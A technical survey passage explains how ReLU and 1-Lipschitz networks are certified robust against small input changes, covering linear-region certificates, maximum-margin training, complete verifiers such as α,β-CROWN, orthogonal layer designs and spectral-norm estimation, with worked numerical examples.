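*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) derives a certificate from two distances. The wall distance is the smallest value of |v·x + c| / ‖v‖\* over all hidden units, where ‖v‖\* is the dual norm of v. The boundary distance is the radius that the linear formula gives for the local function Vx + a.

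The boundary distance is the exact robust radius if it is smaller than the wall distance. In that case, the nearest point where the local function changes the label lies inside the region, where the network computes the same function, so the network's label changes there too. All closer points are also in the region, so none of them can change the label.

If the edge of the linear region is nearer than the decision boundary, the distance to that edge is only a lower bound on the robust radius. The label can't change within that distance, but the calculation doesn't cover what the network does outside the region.

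Both cases occur in the example network, with distances measured in ℓ2. At point A = (1.6, 0.05), the score is 0.96 + 0.04 − 0.6 = 0.4. The local weights have length 1, so the boundary distance is also 0.4. However, the wall x₂ = 0 is only 0.05 away, which limits the certified radius to 0.05. At point B = (0.5, 0.75), the score is 0.3 and the nearest wall is 0.5 away, so the robust radius is exactly 0.3. The shortest harmful change leads to (0.32, 0.51), where the score is zero.

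At A, the true radius is about 0.60, the distance to (1, 0), which is the nearest point where the network's score reaches zero. The certificate is about one-twelfth of that. The boundary distance is 0.4 because it is measured to (1.36, −0.27), where the local function reaches zero. That point lies beyond the wall, and the network's score there is 0.216. In another network, the score might fall faster beyond the wall, and the true radius could then be less than 0.4.

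Croce and colleagues improve the bound by also examining neighbouring regions. At A, they would switch off the second unit and repeat the calculation on the other side of the wall. The next wall is 1.6 away, so the boundary point at distance 0.60 must be the nearest, and the radius becomes exact. A large network has many walls, and their method checks at most five neighbours. They also require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some changes and increases the certified radii by 20% on average.

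### Training with the maximum-margin regularizer

To enlarge the certified radii, Croce and colleagues add a penalty called the maximum-margin regularizer to the training loss. For each training input it equals

max(0, 1 − wall distance / γ_B) + max(0, 1 − boundary distance / γ_D)

where γ_B and γ_D are the distances the designer would like to reach. The boundary distance counts as negative when the network misclassifies the input. With both targets set to 0.5, point A has a penalty of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, mostly because of the wall, and point B has a penalty of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. In practice, training averages over several of the nearest walls and boundaries, so that each update moves more than one.

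Because the regularizer is only a penalty, the certificate comes from computing both distances at each test input after training.

The table shows ℓ2 results for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing, and the traffic signs are German. For comparison, the last column gives the bound from Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's 2018 method, which replaces each ReLU with linear bounds and can certify input changes that cross from one linear region into another.

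| Dataset | Exact radius found, ordinary training | Exact radius found, regularized | Average certified radius, own region only | Average certified radius, with neighbours | Average certified radius, Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02% of inputs | 0.20% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.37% | 11.22% | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Traffic signs | 1.12% | over 99% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

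On traffic signs, the simple geometric calculation almost always gives the exact radius. On MNIST, it gives less than a third of the radius that Wong and Kolter's method proves for the same network. For convolutional networks, it finds the exact radius for at most 0.09% of inputs on any of the three datasets.

Exact radii also let researchers measure how much an attack overestimates the smallest harmful change. Croce and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimisation-based search for the smallest harmful ℓ2 change, on the traffic-sign network. For 18.5% of the test images, the change it found was at least 10% longer than the true minimum, and in the worst case 235% longer. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while the region calculation took 1,701.

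### Why distant walls help other certifiers

Moving the boundaries of the linear regions away from an input also makes a network easier to certify by other methods. Units switch on or off only at these boundaries, so if no boundary crosses the allowed set of changes, no unit switches within it. Switching units are the main difficulty for the solver-based method of Tjeng and colleagues. On an ordinary convolutional MNIST network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, that solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and left nearly all of them undecided. On regularized networks, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and decided at least 99.3%.

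Much of the certified robustness depends on the regularizer's wall term. When Croce and colleagues trained on MNIST with only the boundary term, the average ℓ2 change that an attack needed stayed at 1.69, but the average certified radius fell from 0.69 to 0.35.

The best overall results came from combining the regularizer with adversarial training. The next table gives these results for convolutional networks under ℓ∞ changes, with error rates converted to accuracies. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An input counts as certified if either Wong and Kolter's bound or the solver proved it robust, so these figures don't measure the region certificate.

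| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, combined training | Certified accuracy, combined training | Empirical robust accuracy, combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.09% | 98.81% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 90.50% | 85.50% | 69.3% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs | 4/255 | 92.89% | 85.12% | 61.6% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 75.37% | 64.62% | 45.8% | 52.1% |

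The ordinarily trained networks had a certified accuracy of at most 0.5% on every dataset. Training for certified robustness lowered clean accuracy only slightly on MNIST but by more than ten percentage points on CIFAR-10, even though the allowed change there was only 2/255, or two of the 255 steps between black and white.

For ℓ2 changes, the certified errors of the same kind of network were 9.7% on MNIST and 39.1% on Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.3, 33.2% on traffic signs at 0.2, and 53.3% on CIFAR-10 at 0.1. Networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method did better on every dataset except traffic signs. Croce and colleagues expected this, because the evaluation used the bound that Wong and Kolter's method optimises.

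### Training for a stable gradient

In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) used the same geometry for a different purpose, to keep gradient-based explanations the same when the input changes slightly. Two of them had earlier designed self-explaining networks, but this paper deals with ordinary ones. The three certify a region in which the gradient is exactly constant, whereas other researchers have used penalties that encourage approximate local linearity as an empirical defence against attacks.

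Their certificate is the wall distance alone. A unit's wall is |z| / ‖∇z‖ away in ℓ2, where ∇z is the gradient of the unit's z with respect to the input. Maximising this ratio directly makes training unstable, so the penalty treats its two parts separately:

‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|)

The first term keeps the gradient small, the second pushes z away from zero, and C sets the balance between them. Training averages this penalty over the units where it is highest, or over all units.

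Computing a gradient for every hidden unit is slow. In one MNIST test, a training step took 0.0013 seconds without the penalty and 0.31 seconds when ordinary backpropagation computed all the gradients. Lee and colleagues avoid backpropagation by fixing the activation pattern and passing a set of simple test inputs through the resulting linear network. Estimating the penalty from three randomly chosen input coordinates reduced the time to 0.0030 seconds.

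They tested a four-layer network on MNIST, and a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step, on recordings of nine speakers pronouncing Japanese vowels. The table gives the median ℓ2 wall distance over the test inputs.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST median wall distance | Vowels accuracy | Vowels median wall distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 98% | 0.00006 |
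| Penalty, same accuracy | 98% | 0.0092 | 98% | 0.00021 |
| Penalty, one point less accurate | 97% | 0.0297 | 97% | 0.00125 |

These are large relative gains, but the regions are still very small. On MNIST, a distance of 0.0297 lets all 784 pixels change by about 0.001 each, roughly a quarter of one grey level. The vowel results are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned the settings on the test set.

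The certificate required too much computation for 299 by 299 pixel photographs from Caltech-256, a dataset with 256 object classes. Lee and colleagues instead sampled changed versions of the images and measured how much the gradient moved. The penalty reduced the median of the largest gradient change they found from 1,118 to 1,047, about 6%. Because this result comes from sampling, it is evidence of slightly more stable gradients but not a guarantee.

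The wall distance could also supply the Lipschitz constants missing from the conditional certificate for self-explaining networks. If the encoder h and the coefficient network θ both consist of ReLU units, both are affine up to the nearest wall of either network, so their Lipschitz constants there are the norms of their local weight matrices. The bound derived for the prediction θ(x)·h(x) still applies, even though the prediction is a product of two affine functions and therefore not linear. However, the certified radius can't exceed the wall distance. A model with a large enough margin for a radius of 0.30 could be certified only to 0.0006 if its walls were as close as those in the ordinary MNIST network.

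### A stable label and a stable gradient

One of the two training schemes certifies that the gradient stays constant for any input change smaller than the distance to the nearest wall of the linear region. The other certifies that the label stays constant for any change smaller than both that distance and the distance to the decision boundary.

At point B in the example, the gradient stays at (0.6, 0.8) for all input changes shorter than 0.5, but the label can change at a distance of 0.3. A change of length 0.4 can therefore reverse the label without changing the explanation. At A, the gradient changes at a distance of 0.05, but the label stays the same for all changes shorter than 0.60.

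Lee and colleagues found that some linear regions in their MNIST network, which had 97% accuracy, contained test images of different but similar-looking digits, such as 1 and 7. The network had the same local weights for both images, so an explanation that shows only these weights would be identical for the two, however stable it is.

The gradient-stability penalty doesn't use labels, so it doesn't directly push the decision boundary away from the data. A stable gradient can also be large, in which case a small input change can greatly alter the score. The maximum-margin regularizer addresses an input's distance to both the decision boundary and the edge of its linear region, so it is the better choice for certifying predictions.

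### Letting some units switch

Requiring every unit to keep its state is often stricter than necessary. At A, crossing the nearby wall switches off one unit, and the score then falls no faster than before. Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Sparse Local Lipschitz Predictors*, require only that a chosen set of inactive units stay off. The other units may switch.

A unit that stays off contributes nothing to the output, so its weights can be deleted for the purpose of the proof. What remains is a smaller network that is still nonlinear but usually has a lower Lipschitz bound. Muthukumar and Sulam call the property sparse local Lipschitzness: within some radius r, the chosen units stay off and the rest of the network magnifies distances by at most a factor l. If A is the weight matrix of the final layer, the certified radius is

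min( r, margin / (2‖A‖l) )

The factor 2 allows for a fall in the winning score and a simultaneous rise in a rival's.

Suppose the margin is 1, ‖A‖ = 1, and the network has one hidden layer whose full weight matrix has norm 5. If no unit is required to stay off, the certified radius is 1/10 = 0.10. Suppose instead that 200 inactive units are certain to stay off for changes up to 0.3, and that the weights of the remaining units have norm 2. The second term becomes 1/4, which is less than 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.25. Requiring every inactive unit to stay off might reduce the norm further, but if one of them switches on at a distance of 0.01, the certified radius is only 0.01. At each input, the method searches for the set of units to keep off that gives the largest certified radius.

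Muthukumar and Sulam tested the sparse certificate on networks with two hidden layers of 500 units, using MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They compared it with FastLip and RecurJac, two other methods that bound how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. When training included a penalty that pushed the rows of each weight matrix towards being perpendicular, the sparse certificate gave the best certified accuracy on MNIST and was among the best on SVHN. Without the penalty, RecurJac was best. The sparse certificate was considerably faster than both other methods.

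The sparse certificate is at least as good as one based on the same product of full matrix norms, because it reduces to that certificate when no units are required to stay off. It can still be worse than the region certificate when the walls are far away, since the region certificate is then exact. It also covers only the label, because the local weights and the gradient can change once some units are allowed to switch.

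### Complete verification

A general verifier tries to prove a property over the whole set of allowed changes, however many linear regions that set crosses. If 20 units can switch within the set, there may be about a million activation patterns. With 100 such units, there may be about 10³⁰, far too many to check one by one.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe test problems that illustrate why the exact problem is NP-complete. Each one encodes a 3-SAT formula, a list of conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃ is true", as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. For example, when the inputs are all 0 or 1, a unit computing max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) outputs zero exactly when that condition holds. Two more units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends,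 so requiring it to be zero forces x to be true or false. Deciding whether some input makes all these quantities zero is the same as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

Verifiers avoid listing every activation pattern by bounding the network's output over many patterns at once. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. At point A under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2, x₁ lies between 1.4 and 1.8, and x₂ lies between −0.15 and 0.25. The score is at least 0.6 × 1.4 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.24. This proves that the label stays the same, even though these inputs span more than one linear region.

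However, interval bounds ignore how quantities depend on each other. For example, if the score is 0.5 + max(0, x) − x and x is between −1 and 1, then max(0, x) is between 0 and 1 and −x is between −1 and 1. Adding these intervals gives a lower bound of −0.5, which doesn't prove that the score is positive. Linear bound propagation bounds each ReLU by linear functions of its input. Because max(0, x) is never less than x, the score is at least 0.5 + x − x = 0.5, so it must be positive.

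When linear bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound. It picks a unit that might switch between on and off and treats the two cases separately. Each case has tighter bounds, and the verifier splits again wherever the proof still fails. If it continues long enough, each case contains a single activation pattern, on which the network is linear. For ReLU networks, this search is complete, meaning that given unlimited time it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

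These proofs can extend the label's certified radius far beyond the nearest boundary of the linear region, but the gradient is no longer constant over that distance. To prove anything about the explanation, a verifier would need to check a separate property.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025

The 2025 competition tested these methods by running seven tools on equally priced cloud computers, after an eighth team withdrew. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, which adapts techniques from logic solvers, settled 2,437. These totals include problems from aircraft collision avoidance, database indexing and other tasks, so they don't measure certified accuracy on images.

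The main track included residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that classified colour photographs into 100 or 200 classes. Each tool had 100 seconds per image. The organisers of these tests had already removed the images that a basic form of bound propagation could certify, to keep the problems difficult.

The extended track included vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They were much smaller, with about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%. The allowed change was 1/255 per pixel. The track also included VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the VGG16 problems allowed changes to only one pixel. A large parameter count therefore doesn't by itself show that a tool can certify a network against changes to the whole image.

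Some tools also returned wrong answers. Under the strict rules, Kaulen and colleagues counted 5 incorrect or unsupported results for NeuralSAT and none for α,β-CROWN. Because of rounding, some counterexamples worked on one type of hardware but not on another. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than one millionth, NeuralSAT's count rose to 17, while α,β-CROWN's stayed at zero. The reliability of a complete method's results therefore depends on its implementation. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs of their positive results.

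## Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A complete verifier has to run a new search for every input. A network built with a known limit on how fast its scores can change doesn't need that search. Running the network once gives the margin, and dividing the margin by a constant gives a certified radius. Brau and colleagues review a decade of such designs, most of which have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

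### From a margin to a radius

Suppose a network computes a vector of class scores and has Lipschitz constant L, with ℓ2 measuring changes in both the input and the scores. An input change of length ε then moves the score vector by at most Lε. The margin between the winning class and a rival depends on only two entries of that vector. The most damaging movement lowers the winning score by Lε/√2 and raises the rival's by the same amount, which reduces the margin by √2·Lε. The label can't change while this reduction is smaller than the margin, so the certified radius is

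r = margin / (√2·L)

With a margin of 0.34 and L = 1, the radius is 0.34/√2, or about 0.24. The factor √2 becomes 2 under ℓ∞, because both scores can move by the full Lε at once, and 1 under ℓ1. For a two-class model with a single score, the radius is the absolute value of the score divided by L, as in the linear case.

A large margin does not certify robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two networks around the same CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin of ResNet-56, a standard convolutional network, falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network is 1-Lipschitz and has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Although this margin is 30 times smaller, the network's label is guaranteed not to change over more than three times the distance. The ResNet's margin falls by about 146 per unit of distance on average,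 so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 100.

A radius of 0.24 is still small. If all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image change equally, each can move by only 0.004, about one of the 255 steps between black and white.

### How layer constants multiply

If one layer magnifies distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together magnify them by at most 6. The product of the layers' constants is therefore an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. For a linear layer Wx + b in ℓ2, the constant is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. The offset b doesn't affect the constant because it cancels when two outputs are subtracted. ReLU has a constant of 1.

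The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and divides the second by 3, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 3, so the bound for the pair is 9, although together they return the input unchanged. Ten such pairs in sequence have a true constant of 1 and a bound of about 3.5 billion. The bound is exact only when the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, but here each layer shrinks the coordinate that the previous one stretched.

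Orthogonal matrices, the square matrices for which WᵀW is the identity, avoid this problem. All their singular values equal 1, and so do those of their products, so multiplying the linear layers' Lipschitz constants gives the exact constant for the product of their matrices. Researchers obtain such matrices in three main ways: they penalise departures from orthogonality, compute the matrices from free parameters with a formula, or use an optimiser that keeps them orthogonal at every step.

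### Penalties and parameterizations

Parseval networks use the first approach, with the penalty described earlier on WᵀW − I. Brau and colleagues point out that gradient descent on this penalty alone, with a suitable step size, is a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. Each step replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. But only a few such steps are practical after each training update, so small errors remain and multiply across layers. If the spectral norm ends at 1.02 in each of 50 layers, a radius computed with a constant of 1 could be 2.7 times too large.

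A parameterization is a constraint by construction, so it excludes such errors in exact arithmetic. The network uses W = Φ(θ), where training adjusts θ and the formula Φ keeps the spectral norm at or below 1. One such formula is the matrix exponential:

Φ(θ) = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, where A = θ − θᵀ

Transposing A reverses its sign (Aᵀ = −A), so WᵀW = exp(−A)exp(A) = I and W is orthogonal for every θ.

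For example, let θ have the rows (0.7, 0.2) and (1.2, −3). Subtracting its transpose gives A, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Since A² = −I, the even powers in the series for W = exp(A) put 1 − 1/2 + 1/24 − … = cos 1 ≈ 0.540 in both diagonal entries. The odd powers put −sin 1 ≈ −0.841 in the upper right entry and sin 1 ≈ 0.841 in the lower left. W therefore rotates the plane by one radian. It sends (3, 4) to about (−1.75, 4.69), and both vectors have length 5.

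The guarantee holds only if the program computes enough terms of the series. If it stops after A²/2, the matrix in the example stretches every vector by a factor of 1.118, and 20 such layers stretch it by a factor of 9.3. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (Prach and Lampert, 2023) describes a convolutional version that uses 5 terms during training and 12 afterwards. Twelve terms are ample for the A in the example, but larger matrices need more.

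Convolutional layers require extra work because they apply one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position of an image. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency. The layer is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of these matrices has a spectral norm of at most 1. BRONet, a 2025 design, makes them orthogonal with the formula I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, which reverses the directions spanned by the columns of θ and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. If θ is the single column (3, 4), the matrix sends (3, 4) to (−3, −4) and leaves (4, −3) unchanged.

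Some parameterizations include the activation function, the nonlinear step between linear layers. A convex potential layer computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²)·θᵀ·ReLU(θx + b)

and is 1-Lipschitz as a whole. In one dimension, with θ = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2·max(0, x), which has slope 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x. It is a residual layer, meaning one that adds a correction to its own input.

Parameterizations add computation mainly during training, because the program must evaluate Φ for every layer at each step and differentiate through it. After training, the program can usually compute W once and store it.

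### Optimisation on the orthogonal manifold

The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices. A normal gradient step follows a straight line, so it leaves this surface. For example, adding 0.1 times the example's matrix A to the identity gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 1.005. The product of 1,000 such matrices would stretch vectors by a factor of 145.

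Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead update the weights along the surface. They remove the part of the gradient that points off the surface and multiply W by the exponential of the remaining step. W and the exponential are both orthogonal, so their product is too. The exponential produces only a small update here, rather than the whole matrix as in a parameterization, so a few terms of its series suffice. For the smallest updates, they stop after the quadratic term. With this approximation, a rotation by 0.03 radians stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. To stop these errors from accumulating, they replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data, by setting all of W's singular values to 1.

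They also adapt a technique that stabilises training by periodically moving the weights halfway back to an earlier setting. To keep the weight matrix orthogonal, they return to the earlier matrix and apply half of the rotation accumulated since then. Averaging the earlier and current matrices would break orthogonality. For example, the average of the identity and a quarter turn shrinks every vector by 29%.

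This method works for square matrices but not directly for convolution kernels. To combine information from neighbouring positions, LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels, the separate feature maps in a layer, by one position up, down, left or right. A shift that wraps around the edges only rearranges values, so it preserves length. Hu and colleagues prove that the only wrap-around convolutions that treat each channel separately and preserve all distances are shifts, with or without a change of sign. Averaging neighbouring pixels does not preserve distances, because it turns a pattern of alternating 1s and −1s into zeros.

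A LipNeXt block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them, mixes them again and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the results. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs. Hu and colleagues used this design to train image classifiers with one and two billion parameters.

Controlling the Lipschitz constant could complete the certificate for a self-explaining network, though it doesn't make a deep network interpretable. If 1-Lipschitz networks compute the concepts and the coefficient difference, the radius of about 0.30 from the earlier example holds without being restricted to a particular ball.

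### Training for larger margins

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note in *Pay attention to your loss* that rescaling a deep network's scores does not make it more robust, just as it did not for the linear classifier. Dividing the ResNet's scores by its Lipschitz constant would shrink its margin of 10.2 to at most 0.10, but its decision boundary would still be about 0.07 away. The training loss therefore has to enlarge the margins while the constant stays fixed.

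Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is lower when a classifier gives the correct label a higher probability. An unconstrained network can raise this probability by increasing its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't increase them freely. Suppose the nearest examples of two classes are 0.5 apart. If the boundary is halfway between them, their scores can be no further from zero than 0.25 and −0.25. The sigmoid function turns a score of 0.25 into a probability of only 0.56, so training pushes this correctly classified example towards a higher score almost as strongly (0.44) as it pushes a misclassified example with a score of −0.25 (0.56).

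Multiplying the scores by a factor τ inside the loss changes this balance. With τ = 100, the probability for the correct example is practically 1, and training concentrates on errors and examples near the boundary. With a very small τ, training maximises the average certificate, counting certificates at misclassified inputs as negative. This average is a poor goal by itself. If the two classes are equally common, adding a constant to every score raises the certificates of one class and lowers those of the other by the same amount, so the average stays the same even if the boundary moves into one of the classes. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of classes that don't overlap, the classifier with the highest average certificate misclassifies almost half of the inputs.

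Other losses are designed for a particular radius. At ε = 36/255, a common choice for colour images, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of √2 × 0.141 = 0.20. The hinge loss is how far the correct class's margin falls below this target. A margin of 0.15 gives a loss of 0.05, and any margin of at least 0.20 gives zero.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced GloRo in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). GloRo adds a "not certified" class whose score is the runner-up's score plus the largest possible loss of margin within ε. If the top two classes score 0.60 and 0.26, the extra class scores 0.26 + 0.20 = 0.46 at ε = 36/255. The top class scores higher than this, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.3, the extra class scores 0.68 and the network abstains. Training with cross-entropy on all classes, including the extra one, rewards predictions that are correct and certifiable. It also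 discourages large Lipschitz constants, because they raise the extra class's score.

GloRo replaces the formula's √2·L with a tighter constant for each pair of classes, computed by multiplying the earlier layers' spectral norms by the length of the difference between the two classes' final weight vectors. If the earlier layers' norms multiply to 1 and the final vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the pair's constant is 0.63. The general formula would use 1.90, which is √2 times the final matrix's spectral norm, so its radius would be a third as large.

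Later losses distribute training effort differently across examples. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adjusts the required margin for each example according to its closest rival class. BRONet's loss reduces the reward for enlarging margins that already comfortably exceed the target, so training can concentrate on the other examples.

The resulting certificates take little computation. GloRo certifies a whole batch of inputs in one pass through the network, while randomized smoothing may need 100,000 noisy copies of each input.

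### Why standard attention has no global constant

None of these constructions covers attention, which many current models use, including large language models. An attention layer receives a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each one with a weighted average of the whole sequence. The weights depend on dot products between tokens. Because the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged, a small change to one token can have an effect that grows with the size of the others.

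A sequence of three numbers, s, a and −a, shows how this happens. Suppose the layer gives each number a weight proportional to the exponential of its product with s, and outputs the weighted average. At s = 0, all three weights are equal and the output is 0. As s increases from 0, weight moves from −a to a, and the output initially rises at a rate of (1 + 2a²)/3 per unit of s. For a = 10 the rate is 67, and for a = 100 it is 6,667. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

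A bound may still exist on a limited set of inputs, and researchers have modified attention to obtain a global one. One variant replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance, but its bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. Another, LipsFormer, replaces every component of the transformer, the usual attention-based architecture, with a Lipschitz version. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these variants more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

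### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

A score with a limited slope can still have a decision boundary of any shape. For any boundary, the score can be the distance to it, positive on one side and negative on the other. This signed distance is 1-Lipschitz, and its certificate equals the true robust radius. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after assigning the labels at random. The network learned 99.96% of the labels, so the constraint didn't prevent it from forming a very complicated boundary.

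Large certificates require the right decision boundary and a score that rises at close to the maximum rate on both sides of it. Some layers make this impossible. A simple example is the absolute value |x|, which has slope −1 below zero and 1 above it. An ordinary ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), but the first-layer weights (1, −1) and the second-layer weights (1, 1) each have a spectral norm of √2. Scaling both norms down to 1 gives |x|/2, which halves the margin. No stack of linear layers with spectral norm at most 1 and ReLUs between them can represent |x| exactly, because a ReLU that blocks part of the signal on one side of zero can't preserve the full slope there.

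GroupSort, an activation that Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed in 2019, avoids this loss by sorting the values within small groups instead of setting some to zero. GroupSort with groups of two is called MaxMin. A network can use MaxMin to compute |x|. The first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin puts the larger value first, and the final layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Both linear layers have a spectral norm of 1, so the margin isn't reduced.

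Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed set. However, their proof limits most weight matrices in the ℓ∞ norm, so the result doesn't carry over directly to networks whose layers are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. Prach and Lampert show that it fails for MaxMin networks of this second kind, even with one input. Their counterexample, which no such network can represent exactly, is a function with slope 1 below −1/2, slope −1 between −1/2 and 1/2, and slope 1 above 1/2. The same limit applies to any activation made of two straight pieces, including the absolute value. It also applies to LipNeXt's activation, since rotating a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one and rotating back is the same as sorting them.

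Prach and Lampert propose an activation function with three linear pieces. Networks that use it can represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function with one input and one output. The activation was competitive with MaxMin in certified image classification. Prach and Lampert acknowledge that greater expressiveness need not give better certified accuracy.

Residual connections solve the ReLU problem differently. The one-dimensional convex potential layer uses an ordinary ReLU but computes x − 2·max(0, x), which equals −|x|. Brau and colleagues report that Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded, closed set. It is unknown whether the same holds for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes.

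Under ℓ∞, the limits are more severe. Consider a classifier that should answer "yes" if at least one of d inputs is 1 and "no" if all are 0. If a linear score is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, its absolute weights sum to at most 1. The largest weight that every input can have is therefore 1/d, so turning on a single input raises the score from 0 to only 1/d. With the threshold halfway, the radius is 1/(2d), or about 0.0006 for 784 pixels. Taking the maximum of the inputs instead raises the score from 0 to 1 and gives a radius of 1/2.

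Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove that for this task and similar ones there are datasets on which no network, whatever its size, can exceed 1/(2d) if it has norm-limited linear layers and applies its activation to each value separately. Networks avoid this limit by comparing values with one another, as GroupSort does. In another design, the ℓ∞-distance network, each unit stores a vector and outputs the largest coordinate difference between that vector and the input. Two layers of such units can represent any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no inputs, while MaxMin networks need a depth that grows in proportion to d for some of these functions.

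### Monotone networks, where the constraint explains something

In most of these designs, the Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores can change but doesn't show how individual features affect them. Monotone Lipschitz networks use the same constant to guarantee a human-readable statement, such as "increasing this feature never lowers the score". Kitouni, Nolte and Williams introduced the design in 2021 in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*.

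The construction starts with a network g whose output changes by at most λ times the ℓ1 length of the input change. Changing one feature by a given amount therefore changes g by at most λ times that amount. The designer chooses a set S of features that should only raise the score, and adds them to the output:

f(x) = g(x) + λ·(sum of the features in S)

If a feature in S increases by 2, g can fall by at most 2λ while the added term rises by exactly 2λ, so the total score can't fall. This holds for every input and every setting of the trained weights, so nobody has to test it on examples.

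The same constant gives a robustness certificate. Features in S can change f by up to 2λ per unit and all others by up to λ, so the ℓ1 radius for a two-class model is at least |f(x)|/(2λ). With a score of 0.8 and λ = 1, this bound is 0.4. Because f is monotonically increasing in the features in S, no increase in them, however large, can reverse this positive label. If the other features also change, the label still holds as long as their total change is less than 0.8.

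Kitouni and colleagues used the design to select particle decays for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where physicists had reason to expect certain features to affect the output in only one direction. The guarantee explains only part of the model, because g can still combine the features in ways that nobody can interpret. It also restricts the model to monotone relationships, which reduces accuracy if the real relationship changes direction.

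### When the certifier itself is wrong

All these certificates divide a margin by a Lipschitz constant, so a program that underestimates the constant reports too large a radius. Estimates from sampled inputs can be too low, and so can those from the power method, a common way to compute spectral norms.

The power method starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, which turns it towards the direction that M stretches most. It then estimates the spectral norm as the factor by which M stretches v. M can't stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate is too low until the method has fully converged. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so its estimate is never too low. It repeatedly replaces M by MᵀM, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and finally takes further roots to undo the repeated squaring.

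The table compares the two for a matrix that leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.9. Its spectral norm is 1, and the power method starts from the vector (0.1, 1).

| Iterations | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.902 | 1.134 |
| 3 | 0.904 | 1.011 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 1.00002 |
| 10 | 0.942 | 1.00000 |

The power method's estimate barely changes from the third to the fifth iteration, which could be mistaken for convergence. If the estimate for each layer of a 20-layer network were 0.942 instead of the correct value of 1, the product would be 0.30 and the reported radius would be more than three times too large. Stopping Gram iteration early only makes the radius smaller than necessary.

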